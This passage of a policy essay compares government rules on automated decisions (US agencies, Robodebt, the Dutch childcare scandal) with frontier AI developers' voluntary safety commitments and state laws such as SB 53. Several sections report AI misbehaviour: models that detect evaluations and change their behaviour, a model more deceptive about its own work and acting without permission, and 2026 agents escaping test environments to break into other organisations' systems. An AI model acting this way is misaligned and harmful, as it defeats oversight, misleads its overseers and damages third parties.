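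Each agency has a chief AI officer, who must both promote AI and make sure its use follows the rules. An officer who expects praise for expanding AI may find it hard to refuse a popular system. The officer can also waive a safeguard if it would seriously obstruct the agency's critical work. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to report the waivers they grant.

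Unlike the others, the American rules required agencies to stop using a system by default if they had not put the safeguards in place by 3 April 2026.

This seems to have had some effect. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact systems or moved them back to development, and filled in the compliance details for the 90 it kept. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements. The State Department retired one of its three high-impact systems. The agencies may have had other reasons, but this is better evidence of a mandate taking systems out of use than there is from Canada, Australia or Britain.

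Other agencies complied by deciding that some of their systems were no longer high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it for two systems, including Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. These decisions may have been correct, since a program that helps to draft emails is rarely used to decide anyone's rights. But the invented benefits agency might also reclassify a system to avoid a difficult approval. The agency's own officials make that decision, and OMB sees their reasons only if it asks.

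FedScoop found hardly any waivers. One of the few, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, covered a document search tool that was not high-impact. Agencies have little need for waivers if they can reclassify a system or miss the deadline without consequences. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no update when FedScoop checked. Homeland Security, which was in a long partial shutdown at the time, runs Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app that agents use to identify people in the street.

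*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally of agencies' reports, counts 3,611 AI uses, 445 of them high-impact. For each safeguard, about seven in ten agencies reported nothing. Some of these agencies had no high-impact systems, so the share that broke the rules must be lower.

Congress has required agencies by law to compile this inventory since 2022, but FedScoop reports that the Small Business Administration did not publish its first public inventory until March 2026, two months after that year's deadline. A public agency can fail to meet a legal duty for years if nobody enforces it.

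### Robodebt

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt did not need AI. Its central error was to divide a year's pay by 26.

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office generally knew only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the tax office's figures with the income people had reported to find those it might have overpaid. If someone did not explain a mismatch, the department averaged the employer's figure across the period and treated the result as the person's actual fortnightly income.

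In a simplified example, someone is out of work for the first half of the year and then earns A$2,000 a fortnight, or A$26,000 for the year. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight.

| | Actual pay per fortnight | Pay after averaging | Benefit actually due | Benefit due after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights, out of work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$500 | A$50 |
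| Last 13 fortnights, working and not claiming | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | A$0 | Not claimed |

The person claimed the right amount. After averaging, the department thinks it overpaid them by A$450 in each of the first 13 fortnights and demands A$5,850. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay, which people who move on and off benefits seldom have.

Officials had compared tax and benefit records for years and usually investigated mismatches. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to investigate instead, and might need payslips from a job that had ended years earlier.

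#### Warnings inside government

In December 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with social security law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 nevertheless said that no change in the law was necessary. It also promised savings of more than A$1 billion, so anyone who stopped the scheme would have had to find that money elsewhere.

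After a wave of complaints about Robodebt, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme and reported in April 2017. The report led to clearer letters and better help for recipients, but it did not settle whether the debts were lawful. The government then cited the report to defend the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later found that the two departments involved had misled the Ombudsman's office. An ombudsman can only recommend changes, and this one depended on the departments for much of the evidence.

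People could also appeal to a tribunal, and some won. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a tribunal member and law professor, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. But the tribunal's decisions at that level were unpublished and did not bind the department in other cases. The department could have appealed, which would have led to a more public hearing, but it chose not to. It cancelled the debts of those who won and kept sending the same demands to everyone else.

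#### The court case and the Royal Commission

In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid took the question to the Federal Court. The government cancelled the debt of Legal Aid's first client, Madeleine Masterton, before the court could rule on it. A second client, Deanna Amato, continued with her case. In September the Solicitor-General advised the government that the scheme had no proper legal basis. In November, almost five years after the first legal warning, the government conceded that Amato's debt was invalid.

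The government had claimed A$1.76 billion in debts based on averaging from about 433,000 people, and had collected A$751 million of it. It agreed to refund the money and in 2020 settled a class action for a further A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

The Royal Commission's 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. Its recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, a body to monitor and audit them, and a statutory duty on officials to help the Ombudsman.

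The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. It has a panel for cases that raise wider issues, and the panel's decisions are meant to guide the rest of the tribunal. This could make it harder for a department to lose the same argument repeatedly in private.

From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will also require organisations to disclose certain automated decisions. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* notes that this duty can cover rule-based programs and even spreadsheets. The national framework, by contrast, covers only AI, which it defines as systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's arithmetic. Canada's Directive covers simpler systems but excludes those that merely "automate calculations", so an agency running Robodebt there might have claimed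 that exclusion.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. For several years it used a model trained on past applications to score each new one for the risk of mistakes or fraud, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the staff who checked an application received no explanation of its score, so they could not tell a parent what had looked suspicious.

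The model was only part of the problem. A special anti-fraud team also stopped payments to all clients of childcare agencies it suspected, including parents who had done nothing wrong. When the authority found even a small fault, it often demanded the whole year's allowance back.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the state pays €10,000 and the parents must pay €2,000. If the parents can prove only €1,500 of their payments, a proportionate rule would reduce the allowance by about €417, but the authority could demand back the full €10,000. It also refused normal repayment plans to many parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence, so some lost their homes or jobs. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. People on low incomes, single parents and families with an immigrant background were especially likely to be among them.

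As in Australia, an internal lawyer saw the problem early. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen advised the tax authority that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Managers set the advice aside. That August the National Ombudsman also criticised the authority's treatment of these parents and recommended compensation, but most families waited years for it.

#### The data regulator and parliament

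The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020 that the tax authority had broken privacy law by keeping records of dual nationality that it did not need and by using nationality in its risk model in a discriminatory way. In December 2021 the regulator imposed a fine of €2.75 million. The finance ministry paid it, and the money went back to the treasury. The finding mattered more than the fine because it gave parents official confirmation of something they had struggled to prove.

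Members of parliament, particularly Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, had spent years asking for documents and often received incomplete answers. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath and published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. It concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it also criticized parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. In 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry warned that similar injustices could happen again.

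### Why the existing law did not stop them

Australian law already based benefits on fortnightly earnings, and Dutch law already banned discrimination. A statute repeating these rules would have achieved little. But the Dutch practice of reclaiming the full allowance did need a change in the law, because the country's highest administrative court had accepted that the law required it. The court reversed its position in October 2019, and parliament then passed a law that let the tax authority take hardship into account.

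Better enforcement would have helped in both countries. The Australian Ombudsman could not order the department to stop. The Dutch data regulator had stronger powers, but it reported only after journalists and members of parliament had exposed much of the affair.

People in both countries could get a hearing, but a hearing was useful only if they could see the evidence and if a successful challenge also protected everyone else in the same position. Australians who reached the tribunal could win, but the department then carried on as before. Dutch parents could go to court, but they often lost because judges accepted the harsh reading of the law, and they seldom knew why the authority had picked them out. In Australia, the most important missing element was probably protection for others in the same position. If the department had been required either to appeal Carney's first ruling or to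 stop averaging, the scheme might have ended more than two years earlier.

An impact assessment alone would not have had the same effect. Both governments had sound internal legal advice, but the officials who received it were free to carry on. Level IV of Canada's Directive would at least have sent the decision to ministers outside the department, though Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a proposal that omitted the legal problem.

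Canada is now considering a statutory right for people to ask how an automated system contributed to a decision about them. The Information Commissioner of Canada's *2026 Review of the Privacy Act* (2026) questions why people should have to request explanations that departments could publish without being asked. It also asks how people could correct mistakes in their data if the system holds it in a form they cannot see. A Dutch parent with a high risk score would have faced both problems and would not have known there was a score to ask about.

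## Voluntary safety commitments by frontier developers

A Canadian government department answers questions about its own algorithm, and its answers determine how closely the algorithm is reviewed. Frontier developers making voluntary safety commitments write the questions as well as answer them, and no equivalent of Canada's Treasury Board can penalize self-serving answers.

### How a company safety framework works

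Anthropic published the first well-known framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within a year. All three set out much the same procedure, though the details differ.

The company first chooses a kind of disaster, such as a biological attack, and sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to make that disaster much more likely. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon.

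The company then tests the model. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would be acceptable if the model raised scores to no more than 2.8 times the internet-only level, and significant if it raised them to five times that level. Because the result was just under 2.8 times, Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

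When a model crosses a threshold, the company applies safeguards it promised in advance. Some, such as filters that block dangerous answers, limit what users can get from the model. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the filters. Anthropic applied both kinds to Opus 4.

The company itself makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, a group of staff advises, senior leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. Outside experts can run tests and give opinions, but they cannot overrule the company's decision.

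This resembles the German banks' internal models, where the organisation that makes the estimate also loses out if it is high. The banks' figures could at least be compared with how many borrowers later defaulted, but checking a bioweapons estimate that way would mean waiting to see whether attacks happened. Testing also poses a problem that bank supervisors never faced. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and that access to the weights and training records doesn't solve this.

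Some frameworks also make safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would publicly acknowledge relaxing its requirements. But this clause makes a framework weakest when a competitor is acting irresponsibly, which is when the public most needs other developers to maintain their safeguards.

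### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight promises about AI, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and publishing safety reports. In its announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the Biden-Harris Administration presented the promises as a first step and said it would also pursue legislation.

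*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* rated the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their promises, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. The ratings used public evidence up to the end of 2024.

The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, although Apple had signed the commitments only five months before evidence collection ended. The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

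A zero means only that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence. Only one of the eight promises was to publish anything. A company with excellent security might say little about it, because describing its defences would help a thief. It might also have shared information with a government in confidence. Some of the companies that scored zero on weights mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The 17% figure is therefore good evidence that the public had no way to tell how secure most of these companies were, but poor evidence that their security was weak.

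The scores could also overstate the effect of the commitments. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, and were large developers that might have tested their models anyway. One of the searches covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, months before the first of them signed. Without scores for the same companies before they signed, or for similar companies that never did, nobody can tell how much the commitments changed the companies' behavior.

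The scores also don't show whether companies kept their promises when doing so became expensive. A company could score a point by publishing a list of its model's limitations, which costs almost nothing. The study recommended that future commitments name the evidence that would show a company had kept its word. That would raise the chance of discovering a broken promise, p in the compliance test, even if no penalty followed.

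### Frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined them later. Each company had to state in its framework which risks it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

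METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks in 2025. All 12 were among the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments. Some of the eight signatories not in METR's count, such as Samsung, were not competing to build the most capable models, but others, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, were selling general-purpose models.

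xAI published a draft safety framework in time for the Paris summit, but it applied only to unspecified future models. The company said it would produce a revised version within three months, but missed that deadline in May. In July it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report. It published the revised framework and a report on the model in August.

Established developers also published safety reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published the first report on it about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it had kept them. OpenAI launched its Deep Research agent to paying customers in February 2025 and published the safety report about three weeks later. It issued no separate report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was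 not at the frontier.

These delays may have done no harm, because a company can test a model properly and be slow to write up the results, but customers were meant to be able to read the report before they relied on the model. The delays also fit the compliance test rather well, since the companies kept the easy part of the promise more reliably than the part that slowed them down. Publishing a framework is easy, and most of the leading developers did it. Holding back a finished product for three weeks to complete a report means losing sales and publicity, and several companies chose not to do so.

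### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

A promise to stop training is the most demanding commitment in any framework. Anthropic said in its original policy that it would pause if its models' abilities outran its safety measures, whatever its competitors were doing. This made the policy unusually strict, and defenders of voluntary commitments often cited it.

One smaller retreat came earlier, in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its standard for stronger security shortly before activating that security for Opus 4. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with access to the systems and the skill to copy the weights. Anthropic may have been right that no company could yet stop such a person, but it met the standard partly by lowering it.

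In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. Version 3 of the policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the strictest safeguards for future models are now in the second group. Anthropic promised instead to publish a roadmap of safety goals, grade its own progress towards them, and report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It said it would still delay a model if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

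Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests had turned out to be harder to interpret than it had expected, so a model was often neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. A company could not build the security needed against the best-equipped governments alone. The US government had become hostile to regulation, so the laws that Anthropic had hoped its example would encourage were not coming. And if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not have helped anyone.

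The last argument is the strongest. It follows from the race model, in which a safe developer competing with an unsafe one gets nothing. The new condition also makes some sense, because a pause by the leader slows frontier development, while a pause by a company in third place may not.

Critics replied that competitors were always going to race. A promise to pause regardless of what others do is useful only when they are racing, and Anthropic dropped it when that happened. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, welcomed the emphasis on openness but worried that without fixed triggers the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is in the lead. Two developers with the same clause could each decide that the other was ahead, and neither would have to stop.

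Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause before it ever had to act on it, and gave the disadvantage of acting alone as a reason. Investors had just valued the company at $380 billion, so a long pause would have been extremely expensive. Anthropic made the change openly, and the regular reports may be more useful than a promise that nobody believed. But outsiders who relied on the promise in 2023 would have been relying on text that the company could delete.

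### Models that developers held back

Three days after the new policy appeared, Anthropic kept a different promise despite serious consequences for its business. Its terms barred the US military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The dispute put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million and business with other military contractors.

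That promise held up under pressure. The refusal brought Anthropic benefits as well as losses. Many people admired it, and the company's app briefly became the most downloaded in Apple's American store. A widely publicized refusal earns a developer some of the reputation, R, that an unpublicized safety measure never earns.

In April 2026 Anthropic also declined to put its model Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave up sales and limited access to a group of organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws first. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, so the case shows that a developer can be cautious, but not that its framework caused the caution.

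In September, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but researchers found that it was more deceptive than the previous model about what it had and had not done. They also found that it was more likely to proceed without the user's permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff describes dropping a release in this way as rare for a major developer.

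The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This is evidence of restraint, since both decisions gave competitors time to catch up.

The reason for the restraint is harder to establish. OpenAI's 2025 framework set capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but not for deception or unauthorised actions. Customers also notice those faults, so a release might have lost OpenAI business. And the company made its announcement when the whole industry was under scrutiny, the day before executives were due at the White House to discuss AI's dangers. A purely selfish company might have done the same under that pressure.

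### Voluntary review and escaped agents

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary federal review of unreleased models. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats the order as a reversal, because the administration had taken office promising less oversight. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the administration had rescinded earlier orders on the subject.

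The order limits the review to 30 days to avoid slowing American companies down, and it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). If government testers found on the last day that a model could break into a bank's computer systems, the developer could still release it the next morning.

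Most developers would probably not do that, and the review could still be useful. Government experts know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies don't. A written warning would also make a later disaster much harder to excuse, in court and in public. But these benefits go to the developers that take part, and a reckless one can decline. The Federation mainly fears that a sensible first step will become permanent, leaving a decade of voluntary commitments with no enforceable accountability.

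The order also provides for review shortly before a model's release, which is too late to stop an agent from escaping during earlier testing, as happened in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. In one case, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Beaumont reports that OpenAI's agents also accessed government websites without authorisation.

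A BBC story quoted in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*, a news forum post by lamplighter (2026), says that incidents from June became public only in late September. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face incident. According to Duball's account of that report in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without the appropriate security checks.

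If that is right, it is the most damaging evidence in this record. OpenAI had a published framework, a safety group and a high score for keeping its White House promises, yet the staff who saw the problem, like the benefits agency's data scientists, lacked the standing to slow anything down. Three months later, after the incidents had become public, OpenAI's researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra and the company listened. It may have done so because it had learned from the incidents or because it was under public scrutiny.

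### The Joint Commitment of 29 September

On 29 September Trump met AI executives over lunch and signed the one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon sent senior figures to the lunch but did not sign. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the agreement after talking with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before the lunch.

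The signatories agreed to set up strong internal controls that monitor what their models can do and stop them from hacking, and to give the staff who run these controls enough authority to do so. They also agreed to hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would study the auditors' reports. According to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

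The agreement had no penalties and, at first, no deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding". In October the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that oversees the agreement, told developers to report incidents. It also warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the White House published deadlines (listed in Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The right-hand column of the table gives the least a company could do and still claim to have met each deadline.

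| Deadline | Promise | Least a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Form a small team that cannot delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract with the most lenient auditor available |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Announce distant dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Adopt standards it already meets |
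| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Plan a meeting and postpone it |

Auditors have no set date by which they must finish, and nobody has said what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. The companies will choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did, and the published commitments include no check on the auditors' work.

Still, the dates are an improvement on the 2023 promises, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. The signatories will probably meet most of the deadlines, but this will prove very little because it requires little of them. The commitment will be harder to keep when an auditor reports that a company's controls don't work and the next model is ready to launch. That has not happened yet, so the Joint Commitment remains untested.

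### The Senate bill blocked the same day

On the day of the lunch, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. This procedure skips the usual debate but fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). A bill that fails this way might still have majority support, so the objection shows less about the Senate's opinion than a vote would have.

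Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had also been negotiating a separate safety bill, but both said the talks were at a standstill. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the senators' committee would not act before the November elections. Trump opposed new federal legislation, and the Speaker dismissed the House's earlier proposals as obsolete.

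The threat of a federal law, D in the compliance test, was therefore weak when the companies signed, and the agreement may have weakened it further. In Malhotra's simulations, supporters of regulation usually lost once every company had made even an undemanding promise. That result may not apply here, because the simulations were about other industries and two large AI companies did not join the agreement. But a company that wanted to avoid a law would still have had good reason to offer four modest steps and present them as a first step.

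The threat has since grown. Democrats will lead the next Congress, and LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Bill Gates setting out what they would like its AI laws to contain. The deadlines for the Joint Commitment appeared a month after the election. The pre-emption model would predict this timing, but it may be a coincidence.

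### Arguments over self-policing

The best argument for the agreement is that six competitors accepted the same steps together. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause because being careful alone was not viable. The six companies agreed within about a week, while the Senate could not agree on a text. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the developers as "moving together as one". Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was a start that the whole industry could accept, and not all that it would ever do.

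Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is the most sympathetic outside commentator. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the agreement in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but admits that it leaves questions open. *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) gives a reason to be wary of the alternative to self-regulation, arguing that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and, without clear rules, could threaten constitutionally protected expression.

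Londono's objection deserves more attention than it usually gets. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, no developer can assume it is safe from punishment just because no penalty is written down. But an unwritten penalty is a poor substitute for a legal one, because it may fall on a company that has displeased the administration rather than one whose controls have failed. It gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with the White House. A statute with defined offences and a right of appeal would answer the objection better than a voluntary agreement does.

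Critics doubt that the companies can police themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it was unwise to put "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents, since the consequences will grow as the models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the danger, because the public bears the consequences of the developers' decisions. Senator Chris Van Hollen welcomed OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra but complained that without mandatory standards the country was just trusting the companies to do the right thing.

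That September, David Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, made a more specific objection to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay called for the industry to slow down and compared METR's independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank supervisors are effective only because serious penalties back them up. He also noted that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to delay Anthropic's public share offering.

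The influence of SR 11-7 on American banks supports Karpf's argument. But the German supervisors had the powers they needed and lacked evidence, so a monitor with good access and no authority could still supply the evidence that supervision needs. METR can find that a developer's controls are failing, but it cannot make the developer fix them, and it needs the developer's permission to keep looking.

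Defenders and critics might agree on more than they admit. Amodei, who signed the Joint Commitment, said after the lunch that the mechanism for dealing with AI's risks was "still under discussion". If the signatories sincerely see the commitment as a start, they have little reason to oppose a law that requires what they have already promised. Such a law would add almost nothing to their obligations and would also bind Microsoft, Amazon and any others that did not join.

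### The Dumfries House Principles

In early December, companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed another set of promises, this time in Britain. King Charles had invited people from the industry to Dumfries House in Scotland two months before, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the ten principles. The signatories agreed to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and always under human control, and to respect fairness, human dignity and the natural environment.

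LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They may still help in small ways. For example, an engineer who objects to a launch would have more standing, because they could point out that the chief executive has promised the King to keep AI under human control. But the principles, as LaCasse describes them, contain no threshold, test or date, so it would be difficult to show that a company had broken one. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor, but a company that had released the same model could still have signed the principles at Buckingham Palace two months later and said that it was working hard on honesty.

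## Statutory duties on AI and how they are enforced

It would be hard to prove that a company had broken the Dumfries House Principles, but a legislature can fix that without writing the safety rules itself. The lightest laws only require a developer to have a safety framework and publish it. Stronger laws make that framework enforceable, so a regulator can fine a company for skipping a test it promised to run. Laws can also require companies to report accidents and protect employees who report what their company leaves out. Some replace the company's standard with the government's, and the most forceful let an official stop a release.

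California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models each give governments some of these powers over frontier developers.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a safety framework | Yes | Yes | In effect, through a duty to assess and reduce risks |
| Makes the company's own text enforceable | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, through a code of practice |
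| Compels incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Protects whistleblowers | Some safety staff | Not in this law | Through a separate EU law |
| Sets the standard | No | No | In general terms |
| Can stop a release | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
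| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. Its main duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage.

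The leading developers had already published frameworks, so this part required little new from them. The bigger change is that California can now fine a company that fails to follow its own framework, as an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature explains. But the company still writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which is the kind of change the law allows.

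A law that penalizes companies for breaking their own commitments also encourages them to keep those commitments vague, as American privacy law did. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods. A company that expects such disputes has good reason to make its next framework less specific.

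The fines are also small. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion a year, and its framework requires extra tests that would delay a model and cost it $200 million in sales. If skipping the tests counts as one violation, the company saves $200 million and risks a $1 million fine, which would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $900 million. With that fine, skipping the tests would lose the company money on average if the chance of paying the fine exceeded about 22% (200 ÷ 900).

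SB 53 therefore has to work mainly by producing information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes this as the law's purpose. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, government bodies check the claims, and what they learn informs later laws.

SB 53's reporting rule did badly in its first serious test. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said that the incident did not meet the law's threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law did not require anyone to report a break-in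 that hurt nobody, even though a government could learn a lot from such a near miss.

The public may not see what companies report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports and assessments of internal models from the state's public records law. There are good security reasons for that, but it leaves outsiders depending on the state to read the reports carefully. Employees are another source of information. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the law's protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed such a risk would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

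In August 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and he subpoenaed the company the following month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 15 November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The claim that OpenAI misled people resembles the FTC's case against TRUSTe, and it could succeed even if nobody had a duty to report the break-in. The court has not yet ruled.

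### New York's RAISE Act

The bill New York's legislature originally passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines by 90% and brought the text close to California's.

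The final law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which has experience supervising banks and insurers. The law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record.

Illinois has since passed a similar law that adds a yearly outside audit. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws share the same main elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

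### The EU's first enforcement cases

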